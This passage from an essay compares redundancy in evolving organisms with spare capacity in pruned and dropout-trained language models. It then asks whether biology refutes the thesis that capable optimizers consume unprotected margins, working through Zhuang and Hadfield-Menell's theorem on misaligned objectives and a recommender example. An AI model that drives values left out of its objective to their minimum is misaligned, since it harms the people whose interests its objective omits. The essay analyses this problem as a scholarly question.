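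The bacteria also became more vulnerable to antibiotics they never encountered in the experiment. Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (*Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, 2019) tested 15 antibiotics and found that average susceptibility nearly doubled in the first 2,000 generations. It rose by only about another 36% over the next 48,000, which is about 50 times slower per generation on a logarithmic scale. Populations that had evolved high mutation rates were not significantly more susceptible than the others. Both findings suggest that the bacteria lost tolerance mainly as a side effect of adapting to glucose.

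Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001) reached a similar conclusion about growth at extreme temperatures in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, because mutators had not declined more than other populations. But that comparison covered only 20,000 generations, and Leiby and Marx found that the effect of mutation on diet became clear only later. The antibiotic results are stronger evidence because they extend to 50,000 generations.

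The bacteria improved even on some foods the experiment never supplied. Some mutations that speed up growth on glucose also help with other sugars, since the cell takes them up by the same system. The environment is also less constant than it looks. The glucose runs out every day, and the cells release acetate, on which nearly all the populations had improved by 20,000 generations. In one population, a second type of cell lives partly on material from dead neighbours. Selection may have kept some seemingly useless abilities because they help cells use these by-products.

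Leiby and Marx acknowledge that comparing mutation rates can't settle the cause of every loss. To do that, researchers would have to put individual mutations into the ancestor and measure their effects on both glucose and other foods.

### Bacteria that live inside insects

The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* is an endosymbiont, an organism that lives inside another organism's cells. Its host, an aphid, provides a stable environment and many of the nutrients that free-living bacteria have to make for themselves. Bacteria that become endosymbionts or parasites inside cells can lose up to 95% of their genes.

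Mendonça and colleagues examined whether such bacteria had lost redundant genes faster than other genes. They compared 69 endosymbionts and parasites, which had about 990 genes on average, with 308 free-living bacteria, which had about 3,700. When they grouped related genes into families, 48% of the families in the reduced genomes had only one member, compared with 22% in the free-living bacteria.

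Losing genes at random also leaves more families with one member, so the team simulated random loss from free-living genomes. A real reduced genome with 1,000 genes has about 510 families, while simulated genomes of that size had about 449. Five other simulations made some genes easier to lose, such as longer genes or those next to a gene that was already gone. None of the six simulations produced as many families, or as many single-member families, as the real genomes.

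The genes that disappeared often had a close substitute. In about 90% of gene families, the two most similar members were less alike in reduced genomes than in the genomes of free-living bacteria, as expected if one of each similar pair had been lost. *E. coli* has two interchangeable transketolase enzymes, and *Buchnera* has kept one, along with a more distant relative that does a different job. *E. coli* also has at least seven related phosphatases that act on overlapping sets of molecules. *Blochmannia pennsylvanicus*, an endosymbiont of ants, has one, which can probably process four of the five molecules tested with the *E. coli* enzymes.

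Mendonça and colleagues conclude that selection for robustness weakened in a predictable environment. The pattern could arise without selection against the spare genes, if random mutation removed duplicates while selection protected the last copy of each necessary gene. None of the six simulations included this process, so their failure to match the real genomes doesn't rule out such decay.

Other evidence favours decay as the main route to gene loss. Wolf and Koonin explain that streamlining should produce compact genomes, with short gaps between genes and strong selection against harmful changes to proteins. Endosymbionts and parasites inside cells show weak selection instead, and many still carry broken genes that selection for economy should have removed. Kvitek and Sherlock note that endosymbionts have lost many signalling genes, probably through drift, so this kind of loss can happen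 through either selection or drift.

These bacteria don't fit the idea that weak selection allows redundancy to build up. Only a few cells pass from one host to the next, so drift is strong and selection is weak, yet redundancy has fallen. Mutation in bacteria tends to delete more DNA than it adds, so weak selection usually leads to DNA loss.

It is harder to show that a constant environment caused the decline, because moving into a host also provides a bacterium with ready-made nutrients, shrinks its population and gives it fewer chances to acquire genes from other bacteria. Mendonça and colleagues mention one partial control, a group of marine bacteria called *Pirellula*, which live in a predictable environment and have few duplicate genes despite their very large genomes.

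The speed of loss is also less certain in nature than in the laboratory. Wolf and Koonin report that, across many groups of organisms, gene loss is roughly proportional to time, as expected from decay. Gene loss can also come in bursts, because losing one gene in a pathway makes the others useless.

### How *Prochlorococcus* lost its genes

*Prochlorococcus*, a free-living ocean bacterium, carries out about 10% of marine photosynthesis. Most strains have unusually small genomes, and biologists have often treated them as the standard example of streamlining. On this account, selection is very effective because the bacterium is so abundant, and a smaller genome saves nutrients that are scarce in the open ocean. Smaller cells also have more surface for their volume, which helps them absorb nutrients.

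Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, support this account by comparing 12 *Prochlorococcus* strains with their larger relatives in the genus *Synechococcus*. They estimate that the common ancestor of both groups had at least 2,028 genes. The ten *Prochlorococcus* strains with small genomes have since lost 555 to 631 of these, compared with 120 to 189 in *Synechococcus*. Many of the losses happened before the small-genome strains diverged.

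Sun and Blanchard compared mutations that alter proteins with silent ones, which don't, to judge how strong selection was at the time. Protein-altering mutations should be rare when selection removes harmful changes effectively. The ratio was 0.001 on the branch leading to the small-genome strains, compared with 0.23 in *Synechococcus*. They infer that the population had grown and that stronger selection had removed genes with small benefits.

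Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same branch. They date the main reduction to the Snowball Earth period, more than 600 million years ago, when ice covered much of the planet and these warm-water bacteria may have survived only in small refuges. They used a different measure of selection, which compares radical changes to proteins with conservative ones. A radical change replaces an amino acid with a chemically different one and usually does more harm than a conservative change, which substitutes a similar one. Radical changes were unusually common throughout the small genomes, which suggests that selection was failing to remove them.

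The team then simulated populations of cells with complete genomes to see how small a population has to be to produce this pattern. The share of radical changes rose only when the effective population size fell to about 10,000 to 100,000 or less. That is close to an estimate for one parasitic bacterium with a reduced genome and far too small for efficient streamlining. Simulations with three other bacterial species gave a similar threshold.

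A rough calculation illustrates the effect of population size. Based on the earlier figure for *E. coli*, 1,000 letters of silent DNA use about one part in 100,000 of a bacterium's energy budget. In an effective population of 100,000 or less, this energy drain is at or below the drift barrier. One major group of *Prochlorococcus* now has an effective population of about 17 million, so the same drain is about 170 times above the barrier. Drift may therefore have shrunk the genome, while selection now helps to keep it small, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest.

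The 2024 evidence is indirect, since nobody can measure an ancient population, and the threshold depends on how harmful the simulated mutations were. But it addresses a weakness in the streamlining account, which assumed the population was already enormous when the genes disappeared. Even the modern population's effective size is only about a tenth that of four ocean bacteria with larger genomes. Sun and Blanchard's ratio is also hard to estimate for such an old branch, because many silent letters have probably changed more than once.

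Streamlining may still explain small genomes in other ocean bacteria. SAR11, another very abundant group, exchanges DNA far more often than *Prochlorococcus*. This exchange makes selection more effective by separating harmful mutations from the useful genes around them.

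## Redundancy inside trained neural networks

Like evolution, neural network training produces systems that can lose some of their parts and still work. Developers can often remove a quarter of a language model's layers, or half of its weights, and see little change on some tests. Researchers can also test directly where this tolerance comes from by training the same network with and without random failures, then damaging both versions.

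A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are adjustable numbers, often billions, arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer takes a running total, computes something from it and adds the result to the total. The network converts the final total into a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss. Developers choose the number of parameters before training, so a parameter that contributes nothing doesn't raise the loss.

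### How much a model can lose

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) compares ten models. On some tasks, the performance of large older models such as OPT-30B held steady until they had lost 50% to 60% of their weights. Question-answering performance collapsed in almost every model after it lost more than 40% to 50% of its weights. Newer, smaller models such as LLaMA-3.2-3B declined sooner, perhaps because developers train them on more text per parameter, which leaves less capacity unused.

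Whole layers can also look dispensable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely changed how well a model predicted text. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), layers in the second half of a model don't build further on the intermediate results of earlier layers, and deeper models mostly spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

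A model can seem to tolerate the loss of a layer on one task but may fail on another. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Losing certain layers ruined a model's mathematics or programming but hardly affected its summaries. It also impaired arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the model had to produce only one digit, so the problem wasn't just trouble sustaining long chains of reasoning.

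The researchers then removed 25% of the layers and retrained the models on answers from their intact versions. Llama kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63% on tasks that required writing out a solution. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining on similar problems raised it only to 51.5%.

Studies disagree about whether knowledge or reasoning suffers first. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) finds that cutting the number of weights in versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 harms stored knowledge more than reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) report that pruning harms reasoning models more than it harms ordinary language modelling. Pruning can even make reasoning models slower, because they write more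 reasoning before answering. Which ability suffers first probably depends on which parts the engineers remove and how they choose them. Multiple-choice tests are the easiest for a pruned model, since it only has to rank the answers it is given.

### Parts that compensate for one another

A network can also tolerate damage because its remaining parts change their output to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*. They disabled one attention layer at a time, which brings in information from earlier in the text, by replacing its output with the output from an unrelated prompt. They measured the change in the predicted token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. When they disabled middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

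Researchers who had found similar backups in a smaller model suspected that dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a model during training, had caused them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so deliberate random failures aren't necessary for it. They remarked that the effect looked like "a waste of parameters", since nothing disables layers when the model is in use, and conjectured that training might occasionally break parts by accident and so favor backups.

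Later work suggests that much self-repair is a by-product. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports self-repair in several model families on general text, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Some of it came from a step that rescales the running total before the final prediction. Disabling a part tends to shrink the total, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. This alone made up for roughly 30% of the disabled part's direct contribution.

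Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether backups really switch on when a signal disappears. They varied the signal's strength, λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), while four models judged whether statements were true. A backup that switches on should contribute little until the signal weakens past some point. Instead, the contribution of a typical downstream unit followed a straight line,

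*E*(λ) = *a* + *γ*λ,

where *a* is what the unit contributes without the signal and *γ* is its fixed response to the signal. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those the slope was negative. These 52 are counterweights, which oppose the main signal even in an undamaged network.

Suppose the main part adds 5 to the score and a counterweight subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Deleting the main part also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, and the counterweight appears to have made up 2 points of the loss. Some duplicate genes behave similarly, because deleting one lifts its repression of the other. The researchers chose units whose outputs favoured or opposed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

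Counterweights also help explain why self-repair varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six models on sentences about two people, where the model must supply the name that hasn't been repeated. They disabled attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, until the model had lost 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of that loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about a quarter. The small model's counterweights normally cancelled far more of the right name's score, so deleting the signal also removed more of that cancellation.

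The largest model still had useful backups. In a second test, the researchers removed about 0.85 logits of support, and the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits when they also prevented selected heads from responding. A large model can therefore have many weights it doesn't need and yet compensate poorly for the loss of a part it does need, although this experiment covers only one simple task.

Some of these backups are hard to find while the main parts work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads in the small model GPT-2 by how much harm deleting each one did. Eight known backups ranked near the bottom, but they moved close to the top after the researchers disabled the three heads that normally do the job. As with yeast genes, deleting one part at a time can't distinguish a backup from a part that does nothing.

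### Random failures during training

Ordinary dropout switches off individual values inside a network. Layer dropout skips whole layers, which is simple because each layer only adds to the running total. The new total is

old total + [*m*/(1 − *p*)]·*f*(old total),

where *f* is the layer's computation, *p* is the probability of skipping it, and *m* is 0 if the network skips the layer and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − *p* keeps the layer's average contribution unchanged.

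If one layer is subject to dropout, training minimises approximately

(1 − *p*)·*L*_intact + *p*·*L*_skipped,

where the two terms are the losses with and without that layer. Suppose a backup elsewhere in the network raises the intact loss by 0.01, because it uses capacity that could have done something else, but lowers the loss without the layer by 1. The backup then reduces the average loss if the network skips the layer more than about 1% of the time. Krakauer and Nowak's explanation for spare genes works the same way, with failures during an organism's development in place of skipped layers.

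*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) introduced a version of this method to prepare language models for later pruning. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) tested it on larger models in *Don't Drop Dropout*. They never skipped the first layer and skipped deeper layers more often, up to 80% of the time for the last layer of a model with 3.9 billion parameters. They lowered these rates steadily to zero by the end of training. The table gives the loss on new text, where lower is better.

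| | 1.8 billion parameters, no dropout | 1.8 billion, layer dropout | 3.9 billion, no dropout | 3.9 billion, layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.849 | 1.836 | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Every other layer skipped | 4.260 | 2.282 | 6.446 | 2.129 |
| Last quarter of layers skipped | 3.943 | 2.329 | 3.834 | 2.143 |

A loss of 6.446 means that the damaged 3.9-billion-parameter model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 630 equally likely tokens. With layer dropout, the equivalent number was about eight, compared with six for either intact model. Random failures during training therefore made the models much more tolerant of later failures, while slightly raising the intact loss of the larger model and not that of the smaller one. A model trained without such failures may survive the loss of one layer, but not of half its layers.

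The protection partly matched the failures that occurred in training. When Elhoushi and colleagues dropped only alternate layers, their models became especially good at skipping scattered layers but no better at tolerating the loss of the last ones. The protection was still present when dropout had faded to zero, but training ended at that point, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backups would survive a long period without failures. The backups in Soyer and Pfeiffer's simulated metabolisms did not survive such a period.

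Most developers of large models have stopped using dropout. They originally used it to prevent a network from memorising a small data set, which is less of a risk when the network sees each text only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that ordinary dropout made models trained this way less capable. Elhoushi and colleagues found that a constant rate of layer dropout also raised the loss, but that gradually lowering the rate avoided most of the increase. In a model with 906 million parameters, saving 10% of the training computation raised the loss by 1.3% with a constant, uniform rate and by 0.1% with a gradually falling one.

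### What disappears when size has a price

Large models use a lot of memory, so developers often have reason to shrink them after training. They typically run the model on a sample of text, called calibration data, and remove the parts that contribute least to its output on that sample. The calibration data play the same role as a constant environment in evolution.

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned Qwen3.6-35B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and selects eight for each token. Jha chose which experts to keep using calibration data that were about 70% programming. The first two rows of the table give the share of problems solved on two programming tests. The last row gives perplexity on general conversation, a measure of prediction error equal to e raised to the loss.

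| | All experts | Half kept | A quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.0% | 89.6% | 78.7% |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Perplexity, general conversation | 5.2 | 12.0 | 30.9 |

Removing half of the experts had no detectable effect on the first programming test and a small effect on the second, but perplexity on general conversation more than doubled. Many of the removed experts served other functions rather than being duplicates, as do most of the yeast genes that look dispensable on glucose.

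The choice of calibration data can determine which abilities survive pruning. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3 pruned by half that scored 4% on a programming test when calibrated on a broad mix of eleven domains, but 67% when calibrated on five kinds of writing task.

Rarely used abilities are especially vulnerable to pruning. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reported that pruned image classifiers kept nearly all of their overall accuracy but did worse on difficult images. For *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), Wen, Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights in Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in several languages. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, which is much rarer in training text. The pruned model still held much of the knowledge. Across languages,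 when it could no longer produce an answer but still recognised it among four options, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. On a smaller set of questions, giving the model one worked example reduced the Swahili loss from 23.5 points to 5.5.

Compression doesn't always reduce performance in rare languages this much. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared English with other languages in 40 combinations of task and compressed model. Other languages did significantly worse in nine, but eight of those involved the same task, writing descriptions of internet domains. Part of that gap came from the task itself, because only a non-English description can fail by leaving its opening untranslated.

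### Why ordinary training leaves spare parts in place

Spare capacity in a neural network can persist even if it provides no benefit, because an unused parameter doesn't raise the training loss and training has no equivalent of random mutation to break it. In a cell, by contrast, an unused gene consumes energy, and mutation gradually destroys it.

Many developers add weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, but it penalises the size of each parameter rather than the number of parts. The penalty is usually proportional to the square of the parameter. One part with a weight of 1 then incurs a penalty of 1, while two parts that share the work with weights of 0.5 each incur a total of 0.5. Weight decay can therefore favour spreading a useful job across several parts, although it can also shrink a part that is useless.

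The lack of a penalty on extra capacity explains only why networks keep capacity that is truly spare. The parts used to answer questions in Swahili lower the loss whenever Swahili appears in training, so training tends to preserve them. Pruning on mostly English text can remove them because that text lacks the Swahili examples that made them useful.

Spare capacity inside a network also doesn't show whether a system will leave spare capacity in the world it manages. The factory system in the first section might have a network with half of its weights to spare and still run the stocks down to nothing, because its reward falls when stock is idle but not when weights are. A heavily pruned network could keep generous stocks if its training had rewarded that. Similarly, having a spare gene for taking up sugar doesn't make yeast leave sugar uneaten.

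Layer dropout doesn't change this, because it protects whatever behaviour the network has learned. A network that empties the storeroom would keep emptying it with several layers missing. The network could learn to keep spare stock only if the failures in training included late deliveries and broken machines, as a later section discusses.

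## Whether biology refutes the claim that optimizers consume unprotected margins

The margin-consumption thesis is that a capable optimizer uses up every margin its objective doesn't protect. Whether the slack in organisms refutes it depends on what the thesis claims, which a theorem about AI objectives makes precise.

### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about *L* features of the world, called attributes, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The state of the world is a list of numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), and each attribute *i* has a minimum, *b*ᵢ. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if

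*C*(*s*) ≤ 0,

where *C* rises whenever any attribute rises. The robot's score rises with each attribute in its objective. The theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state *s*\*, then

*s*ₖ\* = *b*ₖ

for every attribute *k* that the objective leaves out.

The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum in the final state, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This would raise its score, so the robot can't have finished optimizing.

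Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem using a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to sum to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

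The table shows one version of this example, in which no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, then leaves the designers worse off than when they started. This doesn't always happen, because an attribute may be tolerable even at its minimum. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

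The result depends on two strong assumptions. One is that all the attributes compete for resources, so lowering any of them always frees something for the others. The other is that the objective gives the omitted attributes no weight. If the score in the example also included diversity, at a tenth of revenue's weight, diversity would settle at about 0.7 instead of zero. The model also has no random shocks, so a reserve can't protect the robot's score in bad times.

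### The case that biology is a counterexample

The argument against the thesis is that capability alone isn't enough to consume unprotected margins, since selection has acted strongly for a very long time and still left some in place. *E. coli* carries idle ribosomes that slow its growth in rich food, and some pairs of redundant genes have lasted for tens of millions of years, although fitness has no separate term for either kind of slack.

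But a margin can affect an objective without having its own term in it. How many descendants an organism leaves depends on almost everything about its body. Idle ribosomes let a starving cell grow sooner when food arrives, and extra bone prevents fractures. The theorem applies only to attributes that do not affect the objective.

To contradict the theorem, a margin would have to use resources that could otherwise raise fitness, bring no benefit in any condition the organism meets, and persist even though selection could remove it. None of the cases in earlier sections clearly does all three. The unexplained dormancy of the wildflower *Clarkia* comes close, but competition between plants may account for some of it.

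Biology shows that the claim that optimizers consume unprotected margins is too broad as informally stated. Some margins, such as the extra strength of most mammal tendons, probably persist because selection can't remove them without damaging something useful, in this case stiffness. An engineer with a stiffer material could make the tendons thinner, which would remove much of the safety margin. The claim should therefore cover only the margins that an optimizer can convert into a higher score.

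### The case that biology confirms the thesis

Biology may support the claim, because slack often disappears when it stops contributing to fitness. Simulated metabolisms lost most of their alternative routes once their medium stopped changing. Crops lost much of their seed dormancy under domestication, and yeast in a constant environment began losing its signalling pathways within weeks.

This argument can become circular because biologists can always suppose that surviving slack has some undiscovered benefit. It is convincing only where they can predict the amount of slack from separately measured conditions. For example, *E. coli* evolved dormancy that lasted roughly as long as its antibiotic treatments, and a model based on rainfall and seed survival explained most of the variation in germination between desert species.

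Other predictions have failed. If robustness were a by-product of selection for living in many environments, metabolic networks that can grow in more environments should survive more combinations of mutations. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* tested this in 489 computer models of the metabolisms of fungi, *E. coli* and related bacteria, and found no such correlation. However, selection depends on how often an organism encounters each environment, and the range in which it could grow doesn't show that.

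A changing environment can also favour specialists. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* compares mutations with the same average benefit that differ in how much that benefit varies between environments. The more variable mutation can be more likely to take over because a long run of favourable conditions can spread it through the population. This advantage can reach a factor of a million when such mutations are rare, but is much smaller when many of them compete.

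### Ageing

Ageing is a stricter test, because maintaining an old body uses resources but adds few descendants. Medawar (1952), in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, argued that the direct influence of selection falls to zero once reproduction ends. At the time, women in England and Wales had nearly all their children by age 45 but could then expect to live about another 25 years. The main causes of death were cancer and cardiovascular disease, which mostly struck people who had already had their children. Mutations that do harm only after reproduction ends can accumulate, much as they do in an unused gene.

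Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, proposed that selection can also favour ageing indirectly, through genes that help in youth and do harm later. He weighted each effect of a gene by the share of lifetime reproduction it can still influence:

*W* = (1 + *m*₁*p*₁)(1 + *m*₂*p*₂)…,

where *W* is the gene's overall effect on fitness, *m* is the size of each effect and *p* is that share. Suppose a gene brings a 2% advantage in youth, when *p* is 1, and a 30% disadvantage in old age, when *p* is 0.05. Then *W* is 1.02 × 0.985, or about 1.005, so selection favours the gene. Williams imagined a gene that helps to harden growing bones but later hardens the arteries.

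Kirkwood and Rose (1991), in *Evolution of senescence*, add that living longer usually involves a trade-off. In Kirkwood's "disposable soma" theory, the body has limited resources and can't use the same ones for both repair and reproduction.

These theories describe something close to the theorem, in which resources move away from upkeep that adds little to the score. They also predict that ageing should begin at sexual maturity, because *p* starts to fall then, long before reproduction ends. Medawar reports that the risk of dying is lowest at about age 12 and then rises smoothly through later life.

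But the body's upkeep doesn't fall to its minimum when reproduction ends, since many people live for decades afterwards. Grandparents can help grandchildren who carry their genes, so selection still acts indirectly. Selection also can't easily remove late repair alone, because much of the same machinery repairs the body at 30 and at 70. Williams also expected selection to favour genes that suppress the harmful late effects of other genes. Ageing therefore supports a gradual version of the thesis, in which a margin shrinks as its contribution to fitness falls.

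### The case that natural selection is a weak optimizer

Some slack may remain because natural selection is too weak to remove it. Lynch (2022), in *Evolution of Cellular Complexity*, argues that mutation and genetic drift can make organisms more complex without making them fitter. This is most likely in larger organisms. They usually have smaller populations, which raises the drift barrier (the smallest fitness difference that selection can act on), and an extra part uses a smaller share of their cells' energy.

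The accuracy of DNA copying shows this limit. Most mutations do harm, so selection should keep favouring more accurate copying. But each improvement prevents fewer mutations than the last, and eventually the next one brings too little benefit for selection to act on. If this is right, species with smaller populations should make more copying errors. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that mutation rates are roughly inversely proportional to effective population size across a 1,000-fold range.

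Some of the cell's machinery also seems needlessly elaborate. Ribosomes do the same job in all organisms, but they contain about 54 proteins in bacteria and about 79 in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. RNase P, an enzyme that trims transfer RNAs, is a stronger example. In bacteria it consists of one RNA molecule and one protein, while the eukaryotic version has five to ten proteins. A few species use a version with no RNA. That version also works, without apparent harm, when researchers put it into species that normally use the RNA.

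Lynch describes how such extra parts can become permanent through constructive neutral evolution. Suppose protein B happens to stick to protein A and covers part of its surface. Mutations that would have destabilized the exposed surface now do no harm, so they accumulate until A can't work without B. The cell then needs both proteins, although it once needed only A.

Weak selection can't explain the slack that uses the most resources, such as the idle ribosomes of *E. coli*. This slack must either bring a benefit or be hard to remove for some other reason. Weak selection also doesn't always increase redundancy. For example, it doesn't in the bacteria that live inside insects.

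A more capable optimizer would treat slack differently depending on why it exists. It would keep a reserve that raises its score, though it might set the reserve's size more precisely. It would remove waste that natural selection is too weak to eliminate, along with many by-products if it could redesign the parts that produce them. Biology therefore doesn't refute the theorem that optimizers consume unprotected margins, and the slack in living things isn't evidence that a stronger optimizer would leave the same margins.

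### Forests that resist only familiar fires

Even slack that raises fitness may protect an organism only against familiar dangers. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, show why with a simple model of a forest. Each square on a grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it. The forest's yield is

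*Y* = *ρ* − ⟨*l*⟩,

where *ρ* is the share of squares with trees and ⟨*l*⟩ is the average share lost to a fire. Empty squares produce no timber, but they can form firebreaks.

Carlson and Doyle built a model forest one tree at a time, always choosing the square with the highest expected yield. Firebreaks formed mainly where sparks were common, and the yield rose above 0.9. But a single tree in a firebreak can let a fire through, and the forest is also vulnerable to changes in where sparks land. If sparks become equally likely everywhere in a forest optimized for sparks clustered in one area, large fires become more common than small ones. Designers can protect against such surprises, but doing so reduces the yield.

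*Complexity and robustness* (2002) argues that this mixture of robustness and fragility is an inevitable feature of complex systems. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports a related trade-off. Networks whose parts respond in proportion to their inputs can't maximize both performance and robustness to changes in their connections.

Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) evolved forests of this kind in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*. They started with 1,000 random 16-by-16 grids, half of them "hares" and half "tortoises". Each generation, every grid left two offspring, with occasional mutations that added or removed a tree. The program scored all the hares on what survived one random spark, and the tortoises on their average yield over every possible spark. It discarded grids that scored below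 0.4 and, if more than 1,000 remained, the worst of those.

Sparks were common in the upper left of the grid, and only about one in 450 was expected to land in the lower right quarter. The hares lost their firebreaks there and filled the space with trees, while the tortoises kept a barrier. The hares usually scored higher, so they took over nearly all of the population. When a spark finally hit the lower right, almost all of the hares died, but the program protected 50. The tortoises then spread until the hares outcompeted them again.

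Without sparks, both types eventually fill every square with trees, as the theorem predicts. The difference between hares and tortoises shows that a margin can be valuable in the long run and still disappear if selection acts many times between the events that make it useful.

Something similar may happen within a single lifetime. In the model in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, the immune system gradually replaces unspecialised cells with cells that remember past infections. It becomes better at resisting common infections and more vulnerable to rare ones, even without accumulated damage.

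### How protection can weaken the parts it protects

Adding protection can also lead selection to favour weaker parts. *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) models a receptor, a protein that detects a particular molecule but sometimes responds to the wrong one. The receptor can avoid errors by holding the wrong molecules less tightly, or by waiting before it sends a signal so that they have time to fall off.

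When errors become more harmful, the best receptor has a longer delay. Its binding can then be less precise than if the delay were fixed, so selection favours a less precise receptor that uses fewer resources. Mutations that reduce precision also do less harm and can accumulate, but Frank expects this effect to be smaller. He calls the overall result the paradox of robustness.

Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, gives an example from computer storage. Engineers once relied on expensive, reliable disk drives. When they began spreading data across several drives so the system could survive a drive failure, they switched to cheaper drives that failed more often.

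Suppose a reliable drive has a 1% chance of failing in a year and a cheap one has a 5% chance. If failures are independent and each drive holds a full copy of the data, two cheap drives have a 0.25% chance of both failing, so the pair is a quarter as likely to lose the data as one reliable drive. Two reliable drives would have only a 0.01% chance of both failing. Engineers who choose the cheap pair give up much of the possible safety to save money.

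The same process could affect the body's defences against cancer. If a new defence evolves, a failure in an older one does less harm, so selection maintains the older ones less strongly. Once they have decayed, losing the new defence would leave the body worse protected than it was before that defence evolved. The paradox supports the thesis on a small scale, because protecting the whole system can leave the margins in its parts unprotected.

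Direct evidence for the paradox is limited. Biologists would need to trace both the origin of a protection and the later decline of the parts it covers. Frank writes that the disk drives are the best case he could find. The protein Hsp90 shows part of the process. It helps other proteins fold correctly, which lets them accumulate mutations that would otherwise make them misfold.

### Can selection between groups preserve slack?

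Slack that puts individuals at a disadvantage might still persist if groups with slack outcompete groups without it. Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in *Studies On Slack* (2020), where "slack" means relief from competition. This relief can let a species reach designs that strict competition would rule out. For example, suppose an eye has three parts that are useless until an animal has all of them, and each part increases the food the animal needs by 1%. Under intense competition, animals with one part lose to rivals with none, so the eye never evolves. If competition is weaker, a few may survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the rest.

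Individuals can't create this kind of slack by competing less, because their rivals would replace them. Scott Alexander makes the same point about protection by imagining a planet where occasional solar flares kill every animal without a magnetic shield. A shield adds 1% to the energy an animal needs. If this lowers fitness by 1% per generation, and half of a population of one million starts out with shields, only about one shielded animal would remain after about 1,400 generations. If the next flare came later than that, the species would depend on new shielded mutants to survive, even though shielding every animal would have taken little extra energy.

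Scott Alexander argues that slack can survive when groups compete and can enforce rules on their members. An animal's cells share genes that limit how often they divide. Animals whose cells follow these limits outcompete those whose cells don't, although a mutant cell can still escape the limits and cause cancer. Universities might similarly compete by offering tenure, which gives researchers time for work that pays off slowly.

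The standard objection to group selection is that selection within groups is usually stronger. Individuals reproduce and die much faster than groups, so those that exploit the restraint of others can spread before their group fails. Williams raised a similar concern about the idea that ageing evolved for the good of the group. He noted that this idea depends on complicated assumptions about population size, isolation and the relative strength of selection at each level, and preferred an explanation based on selection within groups.

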